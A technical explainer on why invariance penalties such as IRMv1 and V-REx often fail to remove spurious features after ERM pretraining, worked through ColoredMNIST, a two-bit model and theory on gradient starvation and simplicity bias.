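# Why standard pretraining can fix spurious features that later invariance penalties fail to remove

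## Environments, invariance penalties and the practice of training with ERM first

An invariance penalty is a term in a machine learning model's training loss that grows when the model behaves differently on data from different sources. It is meant to stop the model from using correlations that hold in one hospital's images, or one country's photographs, but fail in another's. These penalties usually fail when applied to a freshly initialised neural network, so practitioners first train the network in the ordinary way and switch the penalty on later. But ordinary training favours these unreliable correlations, so the network already depends on them by the time the penalty is added. When this dependence survives training with the penalty, it is called lock-in.

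Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the parameters with the lowest risk, meaning the loss (the error on one example) averaged over all the pooled training data. ERM works well when later examples come from the same source as the training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. More of these documents would be an in-distribution test, while requests from the public, which use different words and a more colloquial style, would be an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Low training error is much weaker evidence that the system will do well on the OOD test.

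A model can learn which correlations are unreliable only if they vary in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore keeps the data in separate environments, each collected under different conditions, such as place, time or measuring device. In its example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, green pasture might lie behind 80% of the cows in one environment and 90% in another. Pasture predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments, so it is a spurious feature. The animal's shape is a stable feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. ERM pools the photographs, which discards the information needed to distinguish spurious features from stable ones.

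### ColoredMNIST

The standard test case is ColoredMNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Shape therefore matches the label with probability 0.75 in every environment, and a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate on average. They then coloured each digit red or green according to the final label, so that colour matches the label with probability 0.9 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other, and 0.1 in the test environment, where the relation is reversed.

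A classifier that uses only colour scores 85% on the pooled training data, ten points more than is possible with shape alone, and 10% at test. ERM scored close to this, at 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Since no rule based on colour and shape can beat 85% on the training environments, the network must also have fitted some of the label noise.

### From invariance to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, the part of the network that computes features, and a final layer $w$ that weights them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the search for a representation on which one final layer is optimal in every environment at once:

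$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$, $w\circ\Phi$ is the complete predictor, $\bar w$ is any alternative final layer, and the sum runs over the training environments. The constraint rules out a representation that contains colour, because the best final layer relies on colour more where it matches the label 90% of the time than where it matches 80%, so no single layer is optimal in both environments. A representation that contains only shape satisfies the constraint because its best final layer is the same in both.

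The trouble is that this problem has two levels. Merely checking the constraint for one candidate $\Phi$ takes a separate optimisation in every environment, which is impractical inside the training loop of a large network. A penalty is easier to handle, and the obvious one is the distance between $w$ and the best final layer for each environment. On a small regression problem, though, this distance jumps at exactly the representation that IRM is after: as the spurious feature shrinks towards zero, the best layer compensates with an ever larger weight on it. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measured how far $w$ violates the condition for being optimal, a zero gradient, which varies smoothly. One loophole remained. Shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor lowers the penalty and leaves every prediction as it was. They closed it by fixing $w$, and proved that for linear predictors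 the fixed number 1 is enough. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

$\Phi$ now stands for the whole predictor, which here outputs a single number, and $w$ is a dummy scale factor on that output. The derivative at $w=1$ is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not lower the risk in environment $e$. The constant $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM.

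The fixed scale may make IRMv1 perform poorly when the true weights are small. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, varied the size of the true weights in the synthetic regression problems that earlier work had used to test IRM. IRMv1 beat ERM in all their settings when the weights were near 1, but lost to ERM in all of them when the weights were much smaller.

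V-REx, the method of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), compares the risks themselves:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $m$ is the number of training environments, and $\beta\ge 0$ sets the weight on the variance of their risks. A predictor that uses colour has a lower risk where colour is more reliable, so the variance is positive. Equalising the risks can mean raising the risk in the easier environment. V-REx does not distinguish a poor fit from noise in the labels, and it performs badly when one environment is inherently noisier than another. IRMv1 handles that case better.

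On ColoredMNIST both penalties gave far better test accuracy than ERM:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

These figures overstate how well the penalties work. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRMv1 hyperparameters came from a random search that used accuracy in the test environment. The V-REx experiment reused those hyperparameters. When Kamath and colleagues trained IRMv1 with squared loss and many random hyperparameters, it usually beat ERM in the test environment. But the network with the lowest training objective did worse there than a predictor that always outputs zero.

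*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven benchmarks with explicit rules for choosing hyperparameters, and found no method that reliably outperformed ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports accuracies of 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx on DomainBed's ColoredMNIST when models are selected using only data from the training environments. The penalties can stop a model from relying on colour, but finding hyperparameters that achieve this has usually required using data from the test environment.

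### A two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues reduced ColoredMNIST to two bits, which makes exact calculation possible. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The stable input $x_1=\pm1$ stands for shape and has correlation $c=0.5$ with $y$, which is the same as matching it with probability 0.75. The spurious input $x_2=\pm1$ stands for colour. Its correlation with $y$, written $s_e$, is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two training environments and $-0.8$ at test. The two inputs err independently of each other. The predictor is

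$$f=a\,x_1+b\,x_2,$$

with squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Multiplying out and averaging gives the risk

$$R_e=\tfrac12\left(1+a^2+b^2+2abc\,s_e-2ac-2b\,s_e\right),$$

and the derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty is

$$g_e=a^2+b^2+2abc\,s_e-ac-b\,s_e.$$

Three predictors matter most. The penalty columns leave out the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Risk, $s_e=0.8$ | Risk, $s_e=0.6$ | Test risk | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx variance |
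|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| ERM | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
| Stable only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

ERM puts about twice as much weight on colour as on shape. The sign of its output always follows colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test, and its test risk is nearly double that of always outputting zero. A predictor that uses only shape has a higher training risk than ERM, but its risk is the same in every environment.

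A predictor can have zero IRMv1 penalty without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues changed the ColoredMNIST numbers so that shape matches the label with probability 0.9, and colour matches it with probability 0.8 in one training environment and 0.75 in the other. For large $\lambda$, the optimal IRMv1 predictor then depends on colour even more than the ERM predictor does. When the colour relation is reversed at test time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the stable-only predictor. Training history cannot explain this failure, because it occurs at the exact optimum of the objective. With the original ColoredMNIST numbers, the optimum is the stable-only predictor, so a failure there needs another explanation.

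### Why training starts with ERM

The zero predictor in the table is the reason for the two-stage recipe. Rescaling an output of zero leaves it at zero, so this predictor's IRMv1 penalty is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this solution and expected the risk term to exclude it. They were right about the global optimum, because the stable-only predictor also has zero penalty and has a lower risk.

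Gradient descent is another matter. Close to zero the squares and products in $g_e$ are negligible, and $-g_e$ is roughly $m_e=ac+b\,s_e$. The IRMv1 objective is then about

$$\sum_e\left(\tfrac12-m_e+\lambda m_e^2\right),$$

which is lowest at $m_e=1/(2\lambda)$ in both environments, and that means $a\approx1/\lambda$ and $b\approx0$. With $\lambda=100{,}000$ the stable weight settles at about 0.00001. Any useful growth of the output raises the penalty faster than it lowers the risk, so a model that starts with very small weights stays where it is. Arjovsky and colleagues did warn that the objective is non-convex and sensitive to initialisation.

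V-REx does not have this trap in the two-bit model. Zero output also gives zero variance, but when $b=0$ the two risks are equal for any $a$, so the penalty does not keep the stable weight small. The case for training with ERM first is therefore stronger for IRMv1 than for V-REx.

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the ColoredMNIST result, documents the collapse in practice. In the most common failure, the penalty was too heavy and the network returned the same value for every input. Accuracy stuck at 50% in all environments, and training could not recover. When the penalty was too light, the method reduced to plain ERM, with accuracy above 80% in training and about 10% at test. Starting the penalty weight at zero and increasing it slowly with each epoch (one pass through the data) helped most. This schedule brought test accuracy above 60%,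 but results varied with the random seed, and the decision to stop training relied on test accuracy.

The schedule in the original ColoredMNIST code is more abrupt. In the settings that later projects copied, training lasts 501 steps, and the penalty weight is 1 for the first 190 steps before jumping to the order of 100,000. From then on, the code divides the whole loss by the new weight to keep the gradients at a reasonable size. A weight of 1 is nearly the same as no penalty, because at the ERM solution of the two-bit model it adds less than 1% to the summed risk. With a weight of 100,000, the penalty at the same point is more than 800 times the summed risk.

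The IRM paper does not describe this schedule. Its appendix contains a short regression program that applies a heavy penalty from the first step, though the program starts with every weight at 1, well away from zero. The V-REx experiment on ColoredMNIST used the IRM hyperparameters unchanged, presumably including the schedule.

ERM pretraining is this first stage, in which the network trains on the same task with the penalty off or nearly off. It is different from the general pretraining of large models. It moves the network away from zero, but towards the ERM solution, which puts most of the weight on colour. How long it should last has to be determined by experiment.

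### Three ways to fail

A network that has gone through both stages can still do badly at test, and "lock-in" can name three different faults.

The second stage may leave weight on the spurious feature. In this case the network has learned shape as well as colour, and its features would support a good classifier, but its output still follows colour. In the two-bit model, the weights on shape and colour would have to move from $(0.291,\,0.598)$ to $(0.5,\,0)$, and the second stage does not complete that change.

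Alternatively, ERM may never have learned the stable feature. The two-bit model cannot show this because it provides $x_1$ directly as an input. A real network has to compute a digit's shape from pixels, and it may learn little about shape if using colour has already removed most of the loss. If it hasn't learned shape, removing colour reduces its accuracy to chance.

The penalty may also give no usable signal when a large network fits every training example correctly (interpolation) and with high confidence. The loss is then close to zero in every environment, so the risks are nearly equal, and a small rescaling of the output changes almost nothing. Both penalties nearly vanish, although predictions on new images may still depend on colour. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) contains a theoretical analysis in which IRM degenerates to ERM when a model overfits. In its experiments,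 IRM methods that work in typical settings performed significantly worse with a slightly larger model or less training data. The penalty also gives no signal when the output collapses to zero, but in that case the model fits the training data poorly.

A longer second stage or a larger $\lambda$ might remove a spurious weight that would otherwise persist. Neither can add a shape feature that the network lacks, and increasing $\lambda$ leaves a zero penalty at zero. Poor test accuracy alone does not show which of these three faults is present. Later sections test each one, starting with how ERM comes to depend on colour.

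## How ERM builds up the spurious feature early in training

On ColoredMNIST, ERM favours colour because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does and is easier for a network to compute from pixels. The two-bit model isolates the effect of predictive strength by supplying shape and colour as ready-made inputs of the same size.

### The two-bit model under ERM

In the pooled training data, colour has an average correlation of 0.7 with the label, against 0.5 for shape. Both inputs follow the label, so they also correlate with each other, at $0.5\times0.7=0.35$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, then changes the weights $a$ on shape and $b$ on colour as follows:

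$$\frac{da}{dt}=0.5-a-0.35\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=0.7-b-0.35\,a.$$

Each right-hand side is the average product of one input and the remaining error, $y-f$. At zero weights the remaining error equals the label, so the weights start to grow at rates 0.5 and 0.7. As colour explains more of the label, less error remains for shape to explain, so the term $-0.35\,b$ slows the growth of the shape weight.

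Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them, because $a+b$ approaches its limit at rate 1.35 and $b-a$ at rate 0.65. Starting from zero, the solution is

$$a=0.444\,(1-e^{-1.35t})-0.154\,(1-e^{-0.65t}),\qquad b=0.444\,(1-e^{-1.35t})+0.154\,(1-e^{-0.65t}).$$

| Time $t$ | Shape weight $a$ | Colour weight $b$ | Ratio $b/a$ | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.261 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
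| 1 | 0.256 | 0.403 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| 2.56 | 0.306 | 0.555 | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 0.291 | 0.598 | 2.1 | 0.985 |

The shape weight peaks at 0.306 and then falls slightly as the colour weight keeps growing and removes error that the shape weight had been fitting. Without colour in the data, the shape weight would have risen to 0.5.

The colour weight exceeds the shape weight from the start of training, so test accuracy is 10% however long ERM runs. Stopping early only limits the test risk, which grows as the predictor becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

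The shape weight falls late in training only with squared loss. With logistic loss, which is more common for classifiers, the weights settle at $\log(0.75/0.25)\approx1.10$ for shape and $\log(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$ for colour. Shape ends with the weight it would have had without colour, because the errors in the two inputs are independent. But colour still has the larger weight, and test accuracy is again 10%.

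### A theorem for a two-layer network

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a similar result for a small convolutional network. Each input in their data model has two patches. One contains only Gaussian noise, and the other contains both features:

$$y\,r_\alpha\,\mathbf v_1+y\,r_{\beta_e}\,\mathbf v_2 .$$

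The stable direction $\mathbf v_1$ and the spurious direction $\mathbf v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The random sign $r_\alpha$ is $-1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $+1$ otherwise, so $\alpha$ is the error rate of the stable feature. The spurious feature has error rate $\beta_e$, which differs between environments. On ColoredMNIST, $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta_1=0.1$ and $\beta_2=0.2$.

The network has two layers. Gradient descent trains the filters in the first layer on the logistic loss, while the second layer stays fixed. For each filter, Chen and colleagues tracked its component along $\mathbf v_1$ and its component along $\mathbf v_2$, signed so that a positive value helps classification. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes a linear activation and two training environments, and it requires that

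- all three error rates are below one half;
- the stable feature errs more often than the spurious one does on average, $\alpha>(\beta_1+\beta_2)/2$;
- each environment has enough examples, the initial weights and the noise are small, and the step size is suitable.

If $\alpha$ exceeds the average by at least a small margin, which shrinks as the sample grows, then with high probability both components converge, and the spurious component grows more than the stable one at every step.

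As in the two-bit model, the proof tracks the sum and the difference of the two growth rates. Examples on which both features are right, or both wrong, push the two components equally, so only examples on which the features disagree affect the difference. With the ColoredMNIST numbers, colour is right and shape wrong on 21% of the training examples, and the reverse holds on 11%. Colour therefore gains more at the start, and the proof shows that it keeps its advantage at every later step.

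ERM therefore also learns the stable feature, but more slowly, so it may still be possible to recover it later. The theorem's main restriction is that it assumes a linear activation. Both features are directions in the input and are equally easy to find, so predictiveness alone determines which grows faster. For nonlinear activations, Chen and colleagues extend the argument only to early training, when a wide two-layer network behaves much like a linear model.

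### Gradient starvation

Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{yf})$, the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 for every example at the start. Once the network has used colour to raise an example's $yf$ to 5, it is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. The network then learns almost nothing about shape from that example, even though the digit's shape is still recognisable.

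*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect. It analyzes two features that both identify a class perfectly but differ in how often they occur. The frequent feature reduces the gradient available to the rare one, so the network learns the rare one more slowly. In an experiment, a network trained on modified photographs of cats and dogs relied on light intensity and did not learn finer cues such as whiskers, although the images still contained them.

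*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

so that making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network responding less to feature $j$. Their Theorem 2 proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across the training examples. The stronger feature starves the weaker one. The proof covers binary classification with the logistic loss and weight decay, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. Its features are directions in the space of the network's gradients, which need not correspond to anything as recognisable as shape or colour.

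Pezeshki and colleagues showed how abrupt the effect can be in a small experiment. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The retrained network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary lay very close to the data. A penalty on the squared size of the outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, restored the curve, but longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not.

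Gradient starvation is most severe when the spurious feature can remove nearly all the loss. On ColoredMNIST, colour is wrong for 15% of the training images, and these continue to supply a gradient, so shape reaches its full weight in the logistic two-bit model. A large network can also remove the loss on those images by memorising them.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece. In a $k$-slab feature, the classes alternate in $k$ bands along a line, so the boundary needs $k-1$ pieces.

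Their Theorem 1 concerns data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many coordinates of noise. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. After a constant number of large-batch gradient steps, a network with one hidden layer classifies new examples almost perfectly, but its weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab feature, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The slab weights have hardly moved from their initial values.

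Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits between images left the networks unable to tell the classes apart. Shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged, even though one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

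A network can rely on a spurious feature even when it is less predictive than the stable one, a case that the two-bit model and Chen and colleagues' theorem do not allow for. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy, while several 7-slab features were each 100% accurate. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100%. With the linear feature present, six networks of different sizes scored 94% to 95% on new data, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature allows, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome. However, these datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious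 features in real data are the simple ones.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy as a problem of data compression. Suppose that it takes $L$ bits to describe a predictor and, given the predictor, $H$ bits on average to record each label. For $N$ training examples the total is $L+NH$. A learner that minimises this total prefers a short but less accurate spurious predictor until

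$$N=\frac{L_{\text{stable}}-L_{\text{spurious}}}{H_{\text{spurious}}-H_{\text{stable}}}.$$

If shape determines the label exactly and colour matches it 85% of the time, encoding each label takes 0.61 more bits with colour than with shape. At a 95% match the difference is only 0.29 bits, so the learner needs about twice as much data before it switches to shape. In the original ColoredMNIST, which has 25% label noise, each label takes 0.81 bits to encode with shape and 0.61 with colour. The colour rule also takes fewer bits to describe, so more data cannot make shape preferable.

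Marty and colleagues tested the account on a variant of ColoredMNIST with adjustable noise, training separate networks on datasets of different sizes. Networks switched from colour to shape as the dataset grew, and did so at smaller sizes when colour was noisier. More data could also do harm when the images carried watermarks that were predictive but took many examples to learn, because networks with enough data switched from shape to the watermarks. The predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. Part of this agreement comes from how they measured complexity. They estimated $L$ from how quickly networks learn each feature in isolation, so the theory predicts when a network will switch features but assumes that colour is easier to learn.

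### A linear shortcut to an XOR problem

The accounts so far either assume the stable feature is already available to the network or do not follow a nonlinear network through training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network that has to construct the stable feature as it trains. The inputs are $d$ random signs. The label is $-x_1x_2$, an exclusive-or (XOR), so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own. A third input, $x_3$, equals the label except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples, the minority group. The stable feature $-x_1x_2$ always matches the label but is quadratic in the inputs, whereas the spurious feature $x_3$ is linear.

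Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together, using the logistic loss and fresh batches of examples. Theorem 3.2 assumes that the minority group is very small, with $\varepsilon$ much less than $1/\log d$, and restricts the learning rate $\eta$, the network's width, the initial weight size $\theta$ and the batch size. Under these conditions, the trained network's accuracy is almost 1 on the majority group and almost 0 on the minority group. Training uses as many examples, up to slowly growing factors, as the network would need to learn XOR if $x_3$ were uninformative.

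The proof divides training into three phases:

| Phase | Iterations, up to a constant | Weight on the shortcut | Weight on the XOR signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d}\,/\,(\eta\sqrt d)$ | Takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight | Little growth |
| Ib | $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ | Grows exponentially and comes to dominate | Grows at a similar rate from a much smaller push |
| II | $\left(\log d/\log\log d+\log(1/\theta)\right)/\eta$ | Continues to grow, but more slowly | Almost stops growing |

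In Phase I the two features do not yet slow each other's growth. Both weights grow in proportion to their own size, but the shortcut's growth rate also has a constant term that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. As a result, the network's output follows $x_3$ on nearly all inputs by the end of Phase Ib.

Suppression begins in Phase II, which takes up most of the run. The shortcut now produces an output of size $\bar\gamma$, so majority examples are correct by a margin of about $\bar\gamma$ and minority examples are wrong by about the same margin. The part of the signal's growth that depends on its current size is multiplied by $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so the network learns less about XOR as the shortcut grows. This is gradient starvation in a nonlinear network, and the order of events follows from the training rule.

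This phase depends on the minority group being small, because minority examples counteract the shortcut. If $\varepsilon$ is a constant, they eventually stop its growth. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough $\varepsilon$, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR signal at around step 500. The network then classified both groups correctly, but it still retained the shortcut. Some neurons computed XOR and others computed $x_3$, with little overlap.

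LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solve an idealised version with one neuron. There the shortcut's output settles at $\gamma^*=\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, and the XOR weight grows exponentially at rate $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^*$ until it overtakes the shortcut. Starting from an XOR weight of 0.01, their formula gives these times, in units of $1/\eta$ iterations:

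| Minority share $\varepsilon$ | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 404 |

A short period of ERM can therefore end before the model learns the stable feature, even if longer training would have produced it. Learning that feature takes much longer when counterexamples to the spurious correlation are rare.

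### Shortcuts in the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel offers another way to determine what a network learns first. It measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that training fits independently. For a very wide network with squared loss, the error remaining in pattern $i$ decays as $e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}$, where $\kappa_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

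In the two-bit model, for example, the patterns are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, with eigenvalues equal to the rates found earlier, 1.35 and 0.65. ERM quickly learns what shape and colour have in common, but is slower to learn the difference between them, which determines the answer when they conflict.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the eigenfunctions for a linear network whose data form Gaussian clusters. In a biased dataset, most examples belong to clusters where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and a few to clusters where it does not. Proposition 3.1 shows that directions aligned with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are of similar length, so the network learns the shortcut faster.

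Learning something faster need not mean relying on it more at the end. Proposition 3.2 covers the end of training with squared loss. When the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular, the final weight on cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take centres of length 3, and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. If the variance is 1, the large cluster gets 2.6 times the weight of the small one. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.02. A large majority leaves a lasting bias only when examples within a cluster vary appreciably, as real images do.

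This result also limits what spectral decoupling can achieve. Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, a very strong penalty on the outputs gives the same decision boundary as squared loss, which is biased towards the larger clusters. So starvation under the logistic loss is not the only source of the imbalance.

The researchers then measured a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of birds against land or water and on celebrity faces. On both, the shortcut labels aligned better with the top of the kernel than the true labels did, even though they were less predictive. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, which weakens this evidence. A cleaner test used digits with a patch in the corner, and enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised its alignment. The kernel is also an imperfect predictor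 of the final network, since longer cluster centres raise the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

### When ERM does not favour the spurious feature

In the two-bit model, whichever input has the higher average correlation with the label has the larger weight at every moment of training. In Kamath and colleagues' altered version of ColoredMNIST, shape is the better predictor, so ERM gives it a weight of 0.69 and colour a weight of 0.25. The output follows shape, and accuracy stays at 90% even when the relation between colour and label reverses.

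The rule changes if one feature is easier to learn. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for very wide networks that combines predictiveness with strength. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, the network learns it first when

$$k_{\text{spurious}}\,(2p-1)>k_{\text{stable}},$$

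where the two $k$'s are the strengths of the features. The factor $2p-1$ is the spurious feature's correlation with the label. At $p=0.95$, it needs to be only 11% stronger than the stable feature to be learned first. For a while, the network then misclassifies the average minority example. Fazla and Hashemi leave strength undefined, so the condition explains the order of learning without predicting it for a new dataset. They did observe that order in a ResNet-50 trained on the bird photographs, whose response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

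Doubling the size of the colour input in the two-bit model shows how the two conditions fit together. Let shape now be the better predictor, with correlation 0.7 against 0.5 for colour. The larger input makes colour's contribution to the output grow four times as fast:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=0.7-a-0.35\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=4\,(0.5-b-0.35\,a).$$

Here $b$ is colour's total contribution to the output. It exceeds the shape weight until $t\approx1.1$ and stays below it afterwards, with limits of 0.29 for colour and 0.60 for shape. If colour matches the label 10% of the time at test, accuracy rises from 10% to 85% at the crossing. The next stage of training would therefore start from a predictor that follows colour if ERM ends before the crossing, and shape if it ends later.

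Neural networks can make the same change. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on a two-class version of ColoredMNIST and found that they relied mainly on colour early in training and on the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, whereas random noise in the images increased it. Their theory also predicts that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and small-batch SGD favours the stable feature, but it assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature and that the stable feature determines the label exactly. In the original ColoredMNIST, however, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so further ERM training gives the network no comparable reason to move from colour to shape.

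## What the penalty does to a network that ERM has already trained

When the penalty weight jumps after a long period of ERM, the risk has almost no gradient, so the penalty alone determines the network's initial direction. An exact calculation in the two-bit model gives this direction and the path the network then takes.

### The penalty at the ERM solution

With squared loss, the derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty is

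$$g_e=E_e[f^2]-E_e[yf],$$

the average squared output minus the average product of output and label. A negative $g_e$ means that a larger output would lower the risk in environment $e$, and a positive $g_e$ means that a smaller one would. With the ColoredMNIST numbers this is

$$g_e=a^2+b^2-0.5\,a-s_e\,b(1-a),$$

with shape weight $a$ and colour weight $b$ as before.

The penalty is zero only at zero weights and at the stable solution, $(0.5,\,0)$. Since $s_e$ differs between the environments, both derivatives can be zero only if $b(1-a)=0$. Setting $a=1$ leaves $0.5+b^2$, which is always positive, so $b$ must be zero, and then $a$ is either 0 or 0.5.

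At the ERM solution, $(0.291,\,0.598)$, $g_e$ is $-0.042$ in the environment where colour is more reliable and $+0.042$ in the one where it is less reliable. They are equal and opposite because the ERM solution already has the best scale for the pooled data. Their squares sum to 0.0036.

This penalty is small compared with the increase in risk from giving up colour. The average risk is 0.157 higher at the stable solution than at the ERM solution, so the risk summed over both environments is 0.314 higher. The IRMv1 objective sums both the risks and the penalties, and it is lower at the stable solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 87. If an implementation averages the risks but sums the penalties, the threshold is about 44.

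### A curved valley to the stable solution

The first penalty step from the ERM solution reduces the disagreement between environments. The penalty's negative gradient there is $+0.0102$ for the shape weight $a$ and $-0.0120$ for the colour weight $b$, so the step raises $a$ and lowers $b$. The disagreement depends only on the product $b(1-a)$, and both changes make it smaller.

The straight line to the stable solution looks much less promising, because the penalty at its midpoint, $(0.395,\,0.299)$, is 0.0130, about 3.6 times its value at the ERM solution. Colour has lost half its weight there, but shape has not gained enough to make up for it, so the output is too small in both environments.

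Gradient descent need not follow a straight line, however. Splitting the penalty into two parts reveals an easier route:

$$g_1^2+g_2^2=2\bar g^{\,2}+0.02\,b^2(1-a)^2,\qquad \bar g=a^2+b^2+0.7ab-0.5a-0.7b.$$

The first part of the penalty is zero wherever the output has the best scale for the pooled data. These points form an ellipse that passes through zero, the stable solution and the ERM solution. The ellipse is the floor of a valley around a hill where the penalty reaches about 0.041. The straight line crosses the side of this hill. Along the ellipse, only the second part of the penalty remains, and it falls all the way from the ERM solution to the stable one.

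The lowest point of the full IRMv1 objective moves along this valley as $\lambda$ grows:

| $\lambda$ | Shape weight $a$ | Colour weight $b$ | Average training risk | Penalty | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.0036 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.221 | 0.0024 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.253 | 0.0006 | 0.65 |
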